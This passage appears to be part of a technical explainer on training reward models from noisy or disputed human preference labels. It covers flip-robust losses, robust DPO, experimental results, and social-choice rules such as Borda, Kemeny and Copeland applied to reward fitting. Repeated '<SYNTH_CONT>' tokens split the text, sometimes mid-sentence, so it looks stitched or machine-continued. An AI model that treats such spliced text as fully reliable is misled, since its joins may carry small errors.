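| 3 | +1 | −1 | 0.08 | −0.05 |
| 4 | +1 | +5 | 0.08 | 0.73 |

The preferred answer always has more correct facts, so any reward that uses only facts orders all four pairs correctly. If people label each pair many times and 20 percent of the labels flip, the lowest average loss for a reward that uses only facts is 0.628, with weights of (0.084, 0). The lowest average loss overall is 0.615, with weights of (0.082, 0.130), but those weights misorder comparisons 2 and 3.

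The flipped copies of comparison 1 heavily penalize a large gap on that pair. This keeps the weight on facts small, so facts alone barely separate the other three pairs. Adding weight on clarity greatly improves the fit on comparison 4 and slightly worsens it on comparisons 2 and 3. Counting isn't affected, because the reward that uses only facts contradicts 20 percent of the labels, compared with 50 percent for the Bradley-Terry fit.

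With 10 percent of labels flipped, the fit still gets comparisons 2 and 3 wrong. At 5 percent it gets them right, but it would fail again if the difference in comparison 1 were 100 facts instead of 20. Long and Servedio prove that for every such loss and any flip rate above zero, some version of the example makes the fit fail. Neither stopping training early nor limiting the total size of the weights prevents this.

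*A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) reports the same failure in an experiment with 21 yes-or-no features, where the best rule is a majority vote of the features. After 100 rounds of boosting with the logistic loss, the mislabeled examples with large margins still had a strong influence, while each example that the classifier needed to fix had little influence.

The restriction to two weights matters as much as the loss. In *What killed the Convex Booster?*, Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022) kept the convex losses and the boosting procedure but let it build other kinds of models, such as decision trees and nearest-neighbor classifiers. On Long and Servedio's data, these models learned the best possible predictions at any flip rate. In the example above, a reward with a separate score for each answer would get all four comparisons right, each with a gap of 1.39.

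That is encouraging for neural rewards, which are far more flexible than a sum of two features. But a reward has to give each option one score, whereas a classifier can treat every pair separately. The reversal of A and B shows that scoring each option freely isn't always enough to predict new pairs.

Wrong labels may also do less harm on typical data than in the worst case. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) analyzes the logistic, squared and hinge losses on data that form two clusters, one for each correct label. If the clusters are well separated and there are enough labels, the error rate stays near zero until the flip rate comes close to one half. The remaining gap is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so four times as many labels roughly halve it. When the clusters overlap more, errors appear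 at lower flip rates. In the paper's experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the damage from flips also depended on the data. But two similar clusters contain no comparison like comparison 1, whose features differ 20 times as much as those of the pairs that the fit gets wrong.

### Symmetric losses

Uniform flips leave the best reward unchanged if the loss is symmetric, meaning that ℓ(g) + ℓ(−g) equals the same constant K for every gap g. Let the clean risk be the average loss with correct labels, and the noisy risk the expected loss after flips. Then

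noisy risk = (1 − q) × average of ℓ(g) + q × average of ℓ(−g)

= (1 − q) × clean risk + q × (K − clean risk)

= (1 − 2q) × clean risk + q × K

If the flip rate q is below one half, 1 − 2q is positive, so the reward with the lowest clean risk also has the lowest noisy risk. We can therefore find that reward without knowing the exact value of q.

The 0-1 ranking loss is symmetric with K = 1, provided the reward has no ties. If one reward misorders 10 percent of pairs and another misorders 20 percent, they disagree with 26 and 32 percent of the labels after 20 percent of the labels are flipped at random. The better reward still has the lower loss, but the gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 6. At a flip rate of q, detecting the smaller gap takes about 1/(1 − 2q)² times as many labels, which is 2.8 times as many at 20 percent and 25 times as many at 40 percent.

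The logistic loss isn't symmetric, because its values at g and −g don't add up to a constant. Their sum rises from 1.39 when g is 0 to 5.01 when g is 5, so flipped labels penalize large gaps.

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves the result for rewards and extends it to errors that depend on position. In its example, the first option is better in 80 percent of pairs, and labelers make mistakes only when the second is better, and then half the time. Swapping the two options at random makes the error rate 10 percent whichever position the better option is in. A swap changes only the sign of the difference between the options' reward scores, so it doesn't affect the fit, as long as position carries no other information about the options.

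### Where the protection stops

The identity needs every pair to have the same flip rate. If pair i has its own rate qᵢ, the noisy risk of a symmetric loss is

average of (1 − 2qᵢ) × ℓ(gᵢ) + a constant

so pairs with more errors count for less. Suppose a reward can correctly order either three close pairs with a flip rate of 40 percent or one obvious pair with a flip rate of 5 percent, but not all four. With correct labels, counting would choose the three close pairs. With the flips, their combined weight is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 and the obvious pair's is 0.9, so counting chooses the obvious pair. A reward flexible enough to order every pair correctly doesn't have to make this choice. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out errors of this kind, although labelers are probably wrong more often when two answers are similar.

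Systematic bias is a bigger problem. Suppose a labeler compares 100 pairs of answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and always picks GPT-4, whose answer is better in 60 of them. Then 40 percent of the labels are wrong, but a reward that always scores GPT-4's style higher agrees with all 100 labels, while the correct reward agrees with 60. No symmetric loss can favor the correct reward here, because the labeler is always wrong on the pairs that GPT-3.5 should win. When a pair's flip rate qᵢ is above one half, 1 − 2qᵢ is negative, so ordering the pair wrongly lowers the loss.

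### Changing the Bradley-Terry loss

Label smoothing mixes each label with a small share ε of its opposite:

loss = (1 − ε) ln(1 + exp(−g)) + ε ln(1 + exp(g)) = ln(1 + exp(−g)) + ε × g

This is the same formula as for random flips, so smoothing mimics label errors and does not correct them. It helps because the loss is lowest at a gap of ln((1 − ε)/ε), or 2.20 when ε is 0.1, so a few consistent labels can't push the scores to infinity. If 20 percent of the labels have already flipped, smoothing by 0.1 raises the effective flip rate to 26 percent and reduces the gap for a true 90 percent preference from 1.05 to 0.81.

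Some developers use the same formula to record how strongly a person preferred an answer. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a version in *Beyond Binary Preferences* that assigns probabilities of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 to four levels of preference, which gives target gaps of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. They object that these probabilities are arbitrary, and instead learn from the data how large a gap each level represents.

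Robust DPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024, removes the effect of flips on average. It replaces the loss ℓ(g) with

((1 − q) × ℓ(g) − q × ℓ(−g)) / (1 − 2q)

This loss, averaged over random flips, equals ℓ(g) on the correct label. For the logistic loss it simplifies to ln(1 + exp(−g)) − g × q/(1 − 2q), where the subtracted term offsets the penalty that wrong labels put on large gaps. The loss is still convex, and with enough labels it solves the four-comparison example.

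However, the correction requires knowing the flip rate, and the loss has no lower limit. At a flip rate of 20 percent, a gap of 10 has a loss of −3.33, and larger gaps have even lower losses. Training on a pair with a single label therefore pushes its gap toward infinity unless something else stops it. Overestimating the flip rate causes the same problem even with plenty of labels. If the true rate is 10 percent, a 90 percent preference appears as 82 percent. Correcting for 20 percent flips gives (0.82 − 0.2)/0.6, or 103 percent, which no finite gap can match.

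A third option is to put the flips into the model. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, use the loss

−ln((exp(g) + a) / (exp(g) + 1)), with a = q/(1 − q)

Apart from a constant, this loss is the negative log-likelihood of Jerdee and Newman's model with luck α = 2q, in which a coin toss decides some labels. At a flip rate of 20 percent, a single label adds at most 1.39 to the loss. The label's effect on the scores is largest at a gap of −0.69 and almost zero at −5.

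Wang and colleagues also give a formula for correcting the gap after an ordinary fit. If h is the fitted gap, the corrected gap is ln((exp(h) − a) / (1 − a × exp(h))), which turns 1.05 back into 2.20. But this formula only applies to a pair of answers, while a reward used in training has to score answers one at a time. The loss above includes the correction in each answer's score.

The proof that overestimating the flip rate does no harm assumes that people would always prefer the same answer if nobody made mistakes. Suppose instead that people truly prefer one answer 90 percent of the time and 10 percent of labels flip, so the labels favor that answer 82 percent of the time. If the analyst assumes a flip rate of 20 percent, the model can never predict more than 80 percent, and the fitted gap between the two answers' rewards grows to infinity. The order is still right, but the reward treats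 a 90 percent preference as certain.

The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + exp(g)), is the probability Bradley-Terry gives to the opposite label. It is symmetric because its values at g and −g add to one, and it approaches the 0-1 loss when scores are very large. The table shows how each method treats a label that the reward strongly contradicts, with q and ε both set to 0.2.

| Method | Loss at a gap of −5 | Loss at a gap of −10 | Pull at a gap of −5 | Convex |
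|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Bradley-Terry | 5.01 | 10.00 | 0.99 | Yes |
| Label smoothing | 4.01 | 8.00 | 0.79 | Yes |
| Unbiased correction | 6.67 | 13.33 | 1.33 | Yes |
| Likelihood with flips | 1.37 | 1.39 | 0.02 | No |
| Sigmoid | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.007 | No |

With the unbiased correction, a wrong label has more influence on the fit than before, and correct labels have to compensate. The last two methods give almost no weight to a label that strongly contradicts the scores. This is useful late in training, but early on the scores may be wrong and the label right.

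The sigmoid loss isn't convex, so the result can also depend on where the search starts. In the earlier example with five comparisons, minimizing this loss in small steps from zero weights leads to weights of about −1.6 on facts and 3.2 on clarity, which agree with three labels and have a total loss of 1.91. Comparison 5 still dominates the first steps from zero because its features differ the most. Starting from weights of (1, 1), the same method keeps increasing both weights, which agree with four labels, and the loss approaches 1.

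The unhinged loss, 1 − g, is both convex and symmetric. Because it is a straight line, the best weights of a given total size point in the direction of the average feature difference. Flips multiply that average by 1 − 2q but don't change its direction. Long and Servedio (2021) show in *The perils of being unhinged* that this loss can misclassify half the examples even when every label is correct, because widening a positive gap lowers the loss as much as raising a negative one by the same amount. In the example with five comparisons, the feature differences add up to −2 for facts and 1 for clarity, so this loss also gives facts a negative weight.

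### Tests with random flips

Nishimori and colleagues compared five losses on pairs of handwritten digits, where a larger digit has a higher true reward. They drew 10,000 training labels from the Bradley-Terry model, flipped some at random, and trained a small neural network for 100 passes over the data. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test pairs on which the network scored the larger digit higher, averaged over five runs.

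| Added flips | Logistic | Hinge | Unhinged | Ramp | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8 | 89.4 | 77.7 | 92.2 | 91.2 |
| 10% | 80.8 | 81.2 | 76.9 | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| 20% | 73.9 | 74.5 | 74.0 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| 30% | 66.2 | 66.5 | 70.0 | 82.2 | 80.9 |
| 40% | 58.3 | 57.6 | 61.6 | 70.8 | 68.8 |

The ramp loss, another symmetric loss, falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 as the gap rises from −1 to 1. The ramp and sigmoid losses did much better than the logistic loss when many labels were wrong. The unhinged loss started with much lower accuracy than the others, though its accuracy fell little at first.

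These differences probably overstate the advantage for language models, which are usually trained on each comparison only once. Flipping labels at a uniform rate shouldn't reverse how a flexible model with plenty of data orders pairs, so the steep fall with the logistic loss looks more like the result of a network memorizing wrong labels over 100 passes through the data.

The same researchers used DPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for one pass over 20,000 comparisons, with either DPO's usual logistic loss or the sigmoid in its place. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the trained model's answers were more helpful than reference answers. As the flip rate rose from zero to 40 percent, the win rate on HH-RLHF fell from 84.5 to 79.6 percent with the logistic loss and from 85.8 to 82.1 percent with the sigmoid. On UltraFeedback, it fell from 60.3 to 55.5 percent with the logistic loss and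 from 63.3 to 60.7 percent with the sigmoid. The sigmoid had the higher win rate even without added flips, perhaps because the original labels contain errors, though it could also suit this kind of training for other reasons. The researchers also proved that a correctly ordered reward is enough to improve a language model.

Wang and colleagues tested the likelihood with flips on reward models built from Llama (3 billion parameters) and Qwen (1.7 billion). They used each reward to pick the best of 20 answers, and GPT-5 compared the pick with the model's default answer. The table shows the picks' win rates, averaged over both models and two datasets, HH-RLHF and TL;DR.

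| Reward loss | No added flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 76.0 | 71.6 | 61.5 |
| Label smoothing | 76.5 | 71.3 | 63.2 |
| Unbiased correction | 74.9 | 73.0 | 64.5 |
| Likelihood with flips | 78.3 | 76.0 | 70.0 |

Label smoothing made little difference, as expected from the formula. The unbiased correction helped when there were many flips but did slightly worse than plain Bradley-Terry without them. On UltraFeedback with 8-billion-parameter models and no added flips, the correction lowered Llama's win rate from 68.9 to 63.6 percent and raised Qwen's from 54.3 to 63.9 percent. The likelihood with flips raised both, to 72.5 and 64.6 percent.

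The two studies disagree about whether the unbiased correction helps in direct training. On HH-RLHF with 40 percent flips, Nishimori and colleagues found no benefit, even though they supplied the true rate of added flips. The correction's win rate was 79.7 percent, against 79.6 for ordinary DPO. Wang and colleagues, also using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, measured 84.4 percent against 69.8. They tuned every method separately and used a different judge and different opposing answers. The flips also cost ordinary DPO about 16 points in Wang's test and only 5 in Nishimori's, so the correction had much more lost performance to recover. Neither study tried exact counting. Of the losses tested, the ramp and the sigmoid come closest to it.

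### Flips that depend on length

In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), Cho, Kim and Kim compared random label flips with flips chosen by answer length, which biased the labels toward shorter answers. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF with ordinary DPO, with Dr.DPO, a variant meant to resist noise, and with their own method, GAPO. During training, GAPO adjusts the model slightly to lower the average score gap of a batch, measures how much each pair's gap falls, and gives less weight to the pairs whose gaps fall most. The table gives the accuracy of the fitted rewards in percent.

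| Labels flipped | DPO, random | Dr.DPO, random | GAPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr.DPO, by length | GAPO, by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 65.4 | 65.6 | 51.7 | 62.1 | 63.3 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 64.2 | 64.9 | 54.3 | 49.2 | 58.3 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 62.7 | 62.8 | 54.3 | 48.3 | 56.6 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 58.8 | 59.8 | 52.0 | 44.9 | 52.0 |

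With 40 percent of labels flipped, all three methods lost 6 to 8 points of accuracy when the flips were random and 11 to 21 when they depended on answer length. Dr.DPO handled random flips well but ended up worse than guessing with length-dependent ones. A likely reason is that a reward can learn to prefer short answers, after which the correct labels look like mistakes. GAPO held up best at the middle rates but did no better than DPO at 40 percent. DPO was less accurate with 10 percent of labels flipped by length than with 20 or 30 percent, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

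GAPO is also far from reliable at detecting wrong labels. When 20 percent of the labels were flipped at random, flipped labels made up 16.9 percent of the fifth of the pairs with the most weight. They made up 30.1 percent of the fifth with the least weight, so most of the labels there were still correct.

Pan and colleagues deal with errors that vary between examples more drastically, by leaving out suspect labels. Their method compares each answer's label with the reward's predictions for answers of similar meaning, then drops the worst-fitting labels, up to a chosen share. This doesn't require a single flip rate, but someone still has to choose the share. It also can't help much if labelers make the same mistake on all similar answers, because the wrong labels then agree with one another.

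### What accuracy misses

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) first tested whether people notice wrong labels. Fifty people chose between chatbot answers and then explained some of their choices. On 200 occasions, the page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They noticed only 9 percent of the time. This suggests that asking people to explain their labels won't catch many recording errors. It doesn't mean that 91 percent of their original choices were wrong, since they made those choices before the swap.

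Wu then trained Bradley-Terry reward models of two sizes, 86 million and 2 billion parameters, in one pass over 160,800 comparisons from HH-RLHF, after flipping some labels at random. On 8,552 test comparisons with their original labels, the smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 points with 10 percent of labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20 percent, 4.5 points with 30 percent and 17.4 points with 50 percent. At 50 percent the labels contain no information, so accuracy fell to chance.

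The average score gap shrank much faster, halving at an estimated flip rate of 16.3 percent for the smaller model and 32.6 percent for the larger one. The symmetric-loss identity doesn't apply to the Bradley-Terry loss, but a similar factor explains the rough size of the effect. Early in training all gaps are near zero, and the average gradient on them is proportional to 1 − 2q, which would halve the gap at a flip rate q of 25 percent.

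Individual predictions also changed more than accuracy did. Flipping 10 percent of the training labels reversed the smaller model's prediction on 11.3 percent of the test pairs. Most of these changes canceled out in the accuracy figure. Some of them would probably have happened if Wu had retrained on the same labels with a different random seed.

Which labels were flipped also mattered. Wu reversed either the 30 percent of labels with the largest score gaps or the 30 percent with the smallest. Reversing the close pairs nearly eliminated the average gap, while reversing the pairs with large gaps left most of it. This is surprising, because a flipped label adds more to the Bradley-Terry loss when the gap is large. Wu's explanation is that a reward learns mostly from close pairs. But the test probably exaggerates the harm from ordinary uncertainty, because it reversed every label in the group,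 whereas people who are unsure about close pairs still get about half of them right.

Wrong labels also made the rewards worse at choosing answers. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, used each reward to pick the best, and scored the picks with the reward trained on the original labels. Picking with that reward raised the score by 0.335 over a random answer, while picking with the reward trained on 50 percent flips, which make the labels random, gave no improvement. Yet for every reward, including the one trained on random labels, the score it assigned to its top answer kept rising as the number of answers grew. The reward trained on random labels also relied more on length, with a rank correlation of 0.39 between length and score.

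An audit that tracks only accuracy can therefore miss a substantial increase in wrong labels. Accuracy depends only on the sign of each gap, and random flips mostly change the size. Errors in the test labels hide some of the remaining loss. If test labels have a flip rate of q, then

measured accuracy = q + (1 − 2q) × true accuracy

If 20 percent of the test labels are flipped, a fall in true accuracy from 80 to 75 percent appears as a fall in measured accuracy from 68 to 65 percent. With 1,000 test comparisons, the standard error of one accuracy figure is about 1.5 points, so a measured drop of 0.9 points would look like chance.

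The average score gap on a fixed test set is more sensitive, but it changes with the learning rate, the length of training and any penalty on the scores, so it is only comparable between rewards trained with the same settings. Wu compared five training runs on clean labels with five on partly flipped labels and found that statistical tests could detect the difference even when only 10 percent of labels were flipped. But developers rarely have labels they know to be clean.

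The developers can still measure how sensitive their fit is to wrong labels. For example, they can flip another 10 percent of the training labels, refit with the same settings, and record the change in the average gap, in individual predictions and in the correlation with length. Refitting on the unchanged labels with a new random seed shows how much of that change is ordinary variation. Random flips can't reveal a shared bias, so a second test should flip labels according to a feature such as length. If a few of these flips change the predictions far more than the same number of random ones, the developers should have people recheck the labels where that feature and answer quality point in opposite directions.

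## When labels conflict because people disagree

If 60 percent of people prefer answer A to answer B because A is shorter, and the other 40 percent prefer B because they like longer answers, neither group is wrong. The pair then has no correct label, and the choice of loss becomes a rule for combining people's preferences, much like a voting rule.

*Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) describes two ways to think about an election. The first treats every ballot as a noisy estimate of a true ranking, so a good rule finds the ranking most likely to have produced the ballots. The second assumes no true ranking, and a good rule finds the ranking closest to the ballots. Kemeny's rule, which minimizes the number of pairwise disagreements with the ballots, does both. *Random Utility Theory for Social Choice* (2012) traces the first view to the Marquis de Condorcet, who proposed a model with a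 constant flip rate in the eighteenth century. When a voter's preference conflicts with the final ranking, the first view treats it as a mistake, while the second treats it as a preference that was overruled.

### Telling disagreement from error

Correcting for wrong labels can do harm when the labels reflect real disagreement. If 60 percent of people prefer one response and an analyst treats the other 40 percent as mistakes, correcting for a 40 percent flip rate turns the 60 percent preference into a 100 percent preference. The sigmoid loss has a similar problem, because labels that strongly contradict the scores have almost no effect on the fit, and those labels may all come from one consistent minority.

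Repeated labels from the same person can separate mistakes from disagreement. Suppose everyone prefers A but 40 percent of labels are mistakes. Two labels from the same person then disagree 48 percent of the time, and so do two labels from different people. If people instead have fixed tastes that split 60 to 40 and never make mistakes, different people still disagree 48 percent of the time, but nobody contradicts themselves. With only one label per person, the two cases look the same. Similarly, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when labels split evenly, one comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent population from one divided into two opposed camps. They cite results showing that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the mix of opinions, under some conditions on how rewards depend on features.

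Disagreement can also come from the instructions. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward, such as who the labeler was. In HH-RLHF, some labelers chose the more helpful answer and others chose the less harmful one, so two careful people could give the same pair opposite labels. The paper proposes predicting a range of scores for each answer rather than a single score. A wide range can mean that people are judging the answer by different standards.

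### Two voting rules

When each response has its own score and people compare every pair equally often, Bradley-Terry ranks responses by total wins. Voting theory calls this the Borda rule. Each option gets one point for every option ranked below it on a ballot, so a voter who ranks three options gives them two, one and zero points. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry still follows the Borda rule with hidden context and with a penalty on large scores.

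Halpern and colleagues show that equal numbers of comparisons aren't necessary if both responses in each pair are drawn at random from the same source, such as a chatbot. A response's Borda score is then its chance of beating a random response from that source, so a response can rank higher just because the chatbot often writes something worse.

Counting agreements follows Kemeny's rule. If the majority preferences form no cycle, one order matches all of them, and no other order violates fewer comparisons. But majority preferences can form a cycle even when every person is consistent. If one person ranks three options X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X and a third Z, X, Y, then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by 2 to 1. Three orders tie for the fewest violated comparisons, and the Borda rule gives all three options the same score.

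Many developers collect several labels per pair and keep only the majority verdict, which changes the rule even if they still fit Bradley-Terry. The fit, which needs a penalty to keep the scores finite, then ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. This is called the Copeland rule. For the three responses in the earlier example, A wins two contests, B one and C none, so the order becomes A, B, C, which changes the winner.

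### The three responses as an election

The 30 labels in that example are what ten consistent people would give if six ranked the responses A, B, C and four ranked them B, C, A. Bradley-Terry puts B first, with 14 wins to A's 12, while counting agreements puts A first.

The argument for A is that six people in ten like it best, so it beats each of the others head to head. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), one known failure of the Borda rule is that it can pass over such an option.

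The argument for B is that nobody ranks it last, while four people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favoring broadly acceptable responses over ones with a narrower but more committed majority. They also repeat the usual criticism that the rule can favor bland responses over distinctive ones. Blandness may be acceptable in a chatbot that gives everyone the same answer to a divisive question.

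But B's lead comes from beating C, a misspelled copy of itself. With nine such copies, B would win 94 percent of its comparisons and A would still win 60 percent. Counting agreements puts A first however many copies there are. Chatbots often write several versions of the same answer, so the number of versions in the sample can affect the Bradley-Terry ranking.

Halpern and colleagues describe a fix by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang that gives less weight to responses that closely resemble others. It keeps the fitted rewards stable when someone adds a near-duplicate, provided that replacing a response with a similar one changes people's choices only slightly. That condition fails here, because everyone notices the misspelling. If A gets half the weight and B and C get a quarter each, B still has a higher weighted win rate than A, 57.5 percent to 55 percent, counting a comparison of a response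 with itself as half a win.

The unanimous vote for B over C shows that people agree, but not how much they care, which neither method can measure. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose leaving out this information benefits 80 percent of users by 1 unit each and harms the rest by 10 units each. The average user loses 1.2 units, yet both methods would favor leaving it out, because each label records only which answer a person preferred.

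One theoretical result favors rules based on head-to-head majorities. Halpern and colleagues assume that every person's rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that a number η measures how sharply choices respond to differences in reward. In the worst case, when η is large, the ratio of the best response's average reward to the Borda winner's is at least about η, and it may grow as fast as η². No method that uses one comparison per person can guarantee a ratio smaller than about η/2. Maximal lotteries achieve that ratio by choosing responses at random, with probabilities set so that no other choice beats them on average. If one response beats every other head to head, as A does here, maximal lotteries always choose it. Because these results concern worst cases, they are weak evidence about which rule would serve a typical group of users better.

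People who know the rule may also have a reason to lie. If three of the six people who like A best falsely said they preferred C to B, B's wins would fall from 14 to 11 and Bradley-Terry would put A first. Under counting, the four people who prefer B can't stop A from winning, whatever they report. But by a well-known theorem, every rule for choosing one winner from three or more options can reward lying in some elections, unless one person decides the result.

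### Unanimity and majority consistency

Ge and colleagues judge methods by two requirements. Pareto optimality (also called unanimity) means that if everyone prefers one response to another, the reward must score the preferred response higher. Pairwise majority consistency means that if one ranking matches the majority on every pair, and the reward function can produce that ranking, it must.

With a separate score for each response and balanced comparisons, Bradley-Terry satisfies unanimity. If everyone prefers X to Y, then anyone who prefers Y to a third response also prefers X to it. X therefore does at least as well as Y against every other response and also beats Y, so it has more wins. But Bradley-Terry fails majority consistency, because the majorities in the example rank the responses A, B, C and the fit ranks them B, A, C. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia had already found in *Axioms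 for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (2020) that likelihood fits don't always follow the majority. According to Ge and colleagues, the examples in that paper needed some pairs to have more comparisons than others, whereas every pair in the example here has ten labels.

Counting satisfies both requirements when every response has its own score. When the reward must calculate scores from features, counting can fail unanimity, and Bradley-Terry can fail both requirements.

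### How a linear reward can overrule everyone

Ge and colleagues prove that fitting a linear reward with any of a broad class of convex losses, including the Bradley-Terry and hinge losses, can violate both requirements. They start with three responses on which people disagree and add a near-copy of each. They place the copies so that people disagree about two of them in the same way, but everyone prefers the third copy to its original.

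Suppose the reward can use only a response's length and its number of correct facts. Five people each compare every pair of responses. Three of them like facts and length, and would give up 20 words for one more fact. The other two just want short responses.

| Response | Words | Correct facts | Rank for three people | Rank for two people | Bradley-Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 300 | 20 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
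| P′ | 290 | 20 | 2 | 5 | 0.73 |
| Q | 200 | 20 | 3 | 4 | 0.53 |
| Q′ | 190 | 20 | 4 | 3 | 0.51 |
| R | 100 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0.22 |
| R′ | 90 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.20 |

R′ is shorter than R and has one more fact, so all five people prefer it, but the fit scores it lower. The fit also breaks majority consistency, since the three people's own weights would produce the majority order.

The fitted reward gives 0.22 for every hundred words and 0.0045 for every fact, so a fact counts for only as much as two words. People split 3 to 2 on every pair except R and R′, and a small reward gap fits each of those pairs best. Length alone nearly produces these gaps, because the P, Q and R responses are about 100 words apart. A larger weight on facts would put Q too far above R for a 3 to 2 split. The mistake on R and R′ worsens the fit only slightly by comparison, because they differ by only ten words and one fact.

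(The majority's weights in the published proof don't produce the ranking it describes. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* points out the error and notes that it is easy to correct. The weights used here do produce the ranking.)

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the failure to a limit on the size of the weights. If everyone agreed, the weights could grow until every pair had a large positive gap. When people disagree about a pair, a large gap in either direction raises the loss, which limits the weights. Within that limit, the fit favors the pairs that affect the loss most, which are those whose features differ greatly or whose differences point in a common direction. A pair with a small, unusual difference can then be ranked wrongly even if everyone agrees on it.

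### Following majorities with a linear reward

Counting picks the majority order for the six responses, because that order agrees with 47 of the 75 labels and the Bradley-Terry order agrees with 42. Ge and colleagues prove that, with linear rewards, counting always satisfies majority consistency, but they also give an example in which it violates unanimity.

That example has 20 responses, six people and seven weights. One pair of responses tests whether the first weight is larger than the second, and everyone says yes. Three pairs then test whether the second is larger than the third, three more test whether the third is larger than the fourth, and so on, up to three that test whether the seventh is larger than the first. On every pair in these groups of three, five people say yes and one says no. The majorities can't all be right, because no set of weights can decrease at every step and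 end above where it started. Overruling the majority on a group of three adds 12 violations, raising the number from three to 15, while overruling the unanimous pair adds only six. The weights with the fewest violations therefore contradict the judgment that all six people share.

Using only the majority verdicts doesn't solve this problem. Penalizing a reward for contradicting the majority, with each pair counted once, satisfies majority consistency. But Ge and colleagues prove that no method based only on which side won each pair can guarantee unanimity with linear rewards. In their proof, one response beats all the others, but its features are so close to average that no linear reward can rank it first, so another response must rank above it. Because such a method can't distinguish a 3 to 2 verdict from a 5 to 0 verdict, the response it ranks first could be one that everybody considers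 worse than the winner.

They therefore propose a rule that also uses the unanimous pairs, called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the responses that some linear reward could put there without changing the places already filled or reversing a unanimous pair, and picks the one with the most majority wins. A small linear program checks each candidate, so the number of programs grows with the square of the number of responses. For the six responses, the rule gives the majority order. It satisfies both requirements whenever a linear reward could produce each person's own ranking.

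However, even if the rule gives two groups of people the same ranking, pooling their votes can produce a different one. Counting doesn't have this problem, because the violations in the pooled data are the sum of the violations in each group.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) simulated the construction with 5 to 2,000 comparisons per pair and 30 runs at each size. At 2,000 comparisons, Bradley-Terry violated both requirements in every run, while the new rule did not violate unanimity at any size. But the top-ranked response was equally good for the worse-off group under both methods. The pair that Bradley-Terry reverses is at the bottom of the majority's ranking, so the reversal doesn't affect someone who only uses the best response. The mistake could matter more in training, where a chatbot also learns from differences between mediocre answers.

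### Larger rewards and balanced comparisons

Hollender and Kraiczy show that using a more flexible reward than one with two weights doesn't solve the problem in general. For polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, they construct an example with three people in which a convex loss such as Bradley-Terry's violates both requirements. They construct a similar example for neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and limited weights, in which the loss violates unanimity.

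But the constructions need more responses as the reward function becomes more complex. A reward function of degree 2 needs eight responses, and one of degree 5 needs 32. A network with ten hidden units needs 1,683, and one with 1,000 units needs about 1.5 billion, far more than any preference dataset contains. Smaller examples may exist, and the authors conjecture that the failure extends to transformers, the networks behind chatbots. Still, the proof doesn't show how often a large reward model trained on real comparisons would contradict a unanimous preference.

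Their second approach changes the data. They represent each comparison by the difference between the two responses' features. If these differences are spread evenly across directions and have equal lengths, a linear reward fitted with Bradley-Terry or a similar loss satisfies unanimity, even for pairs that nobody compared. The proof assumes that each person's reward is also linear and that at least two people's rewards differ. With such data, a person's share of the loss depends only on the size of the fitted weights and their angle to that person's own weights. If the fit contradicts a unanimous preference, turning the weights toward that preference without changing their size reduces their angle to everyone's weights. This lowers the loss, so the original weights didn't minimize it.

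Both conditions matter, so evenly spread directions aren't enough if the differences vary in length. An analyst can make the lengths equal by dividing each difference by its length before fitting. For the six responses, with response length in hundreds of words and facts in units of 20, this changes the two weights from 0.22 and 0.09 to 0.03 and 0.92. R′ then scores higher than R, and the whole order matches the majority's, although the directions are still uneven. The result depends on the units, because they determine which differences have equal lengths. Evening out the directions is harder and may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting more of them.

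Majority consistency can fail even with perfectly even data, and Hollender and Kraiczy question whether it is desirable in that case. If 51 percent of people want one set of weights and 49 percent want another, majority consistency requires the reward to follow the 51 percent entirely. A shift of two percentage points would then switch the reward to the other set of weights. In many uses, a compromise would be better.

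Developers sometimes judge answers against a written list of principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and each principle can be treated as a voter. With these two principles, a reward violates unanimity when it gives a higher score to an answer that is both less helpful and more harmful. Unanimity matters more here than with a large group of labelers, who rarely all agree.

### Adding slack to a linear reward

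Sometimes no linear reward can satisfy every unanimous preference, and the rule that Ge and colleagues propose then returns nothing. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy give each response in the dataset a correction, called slack:

reward of response c = w·x_c + s_c

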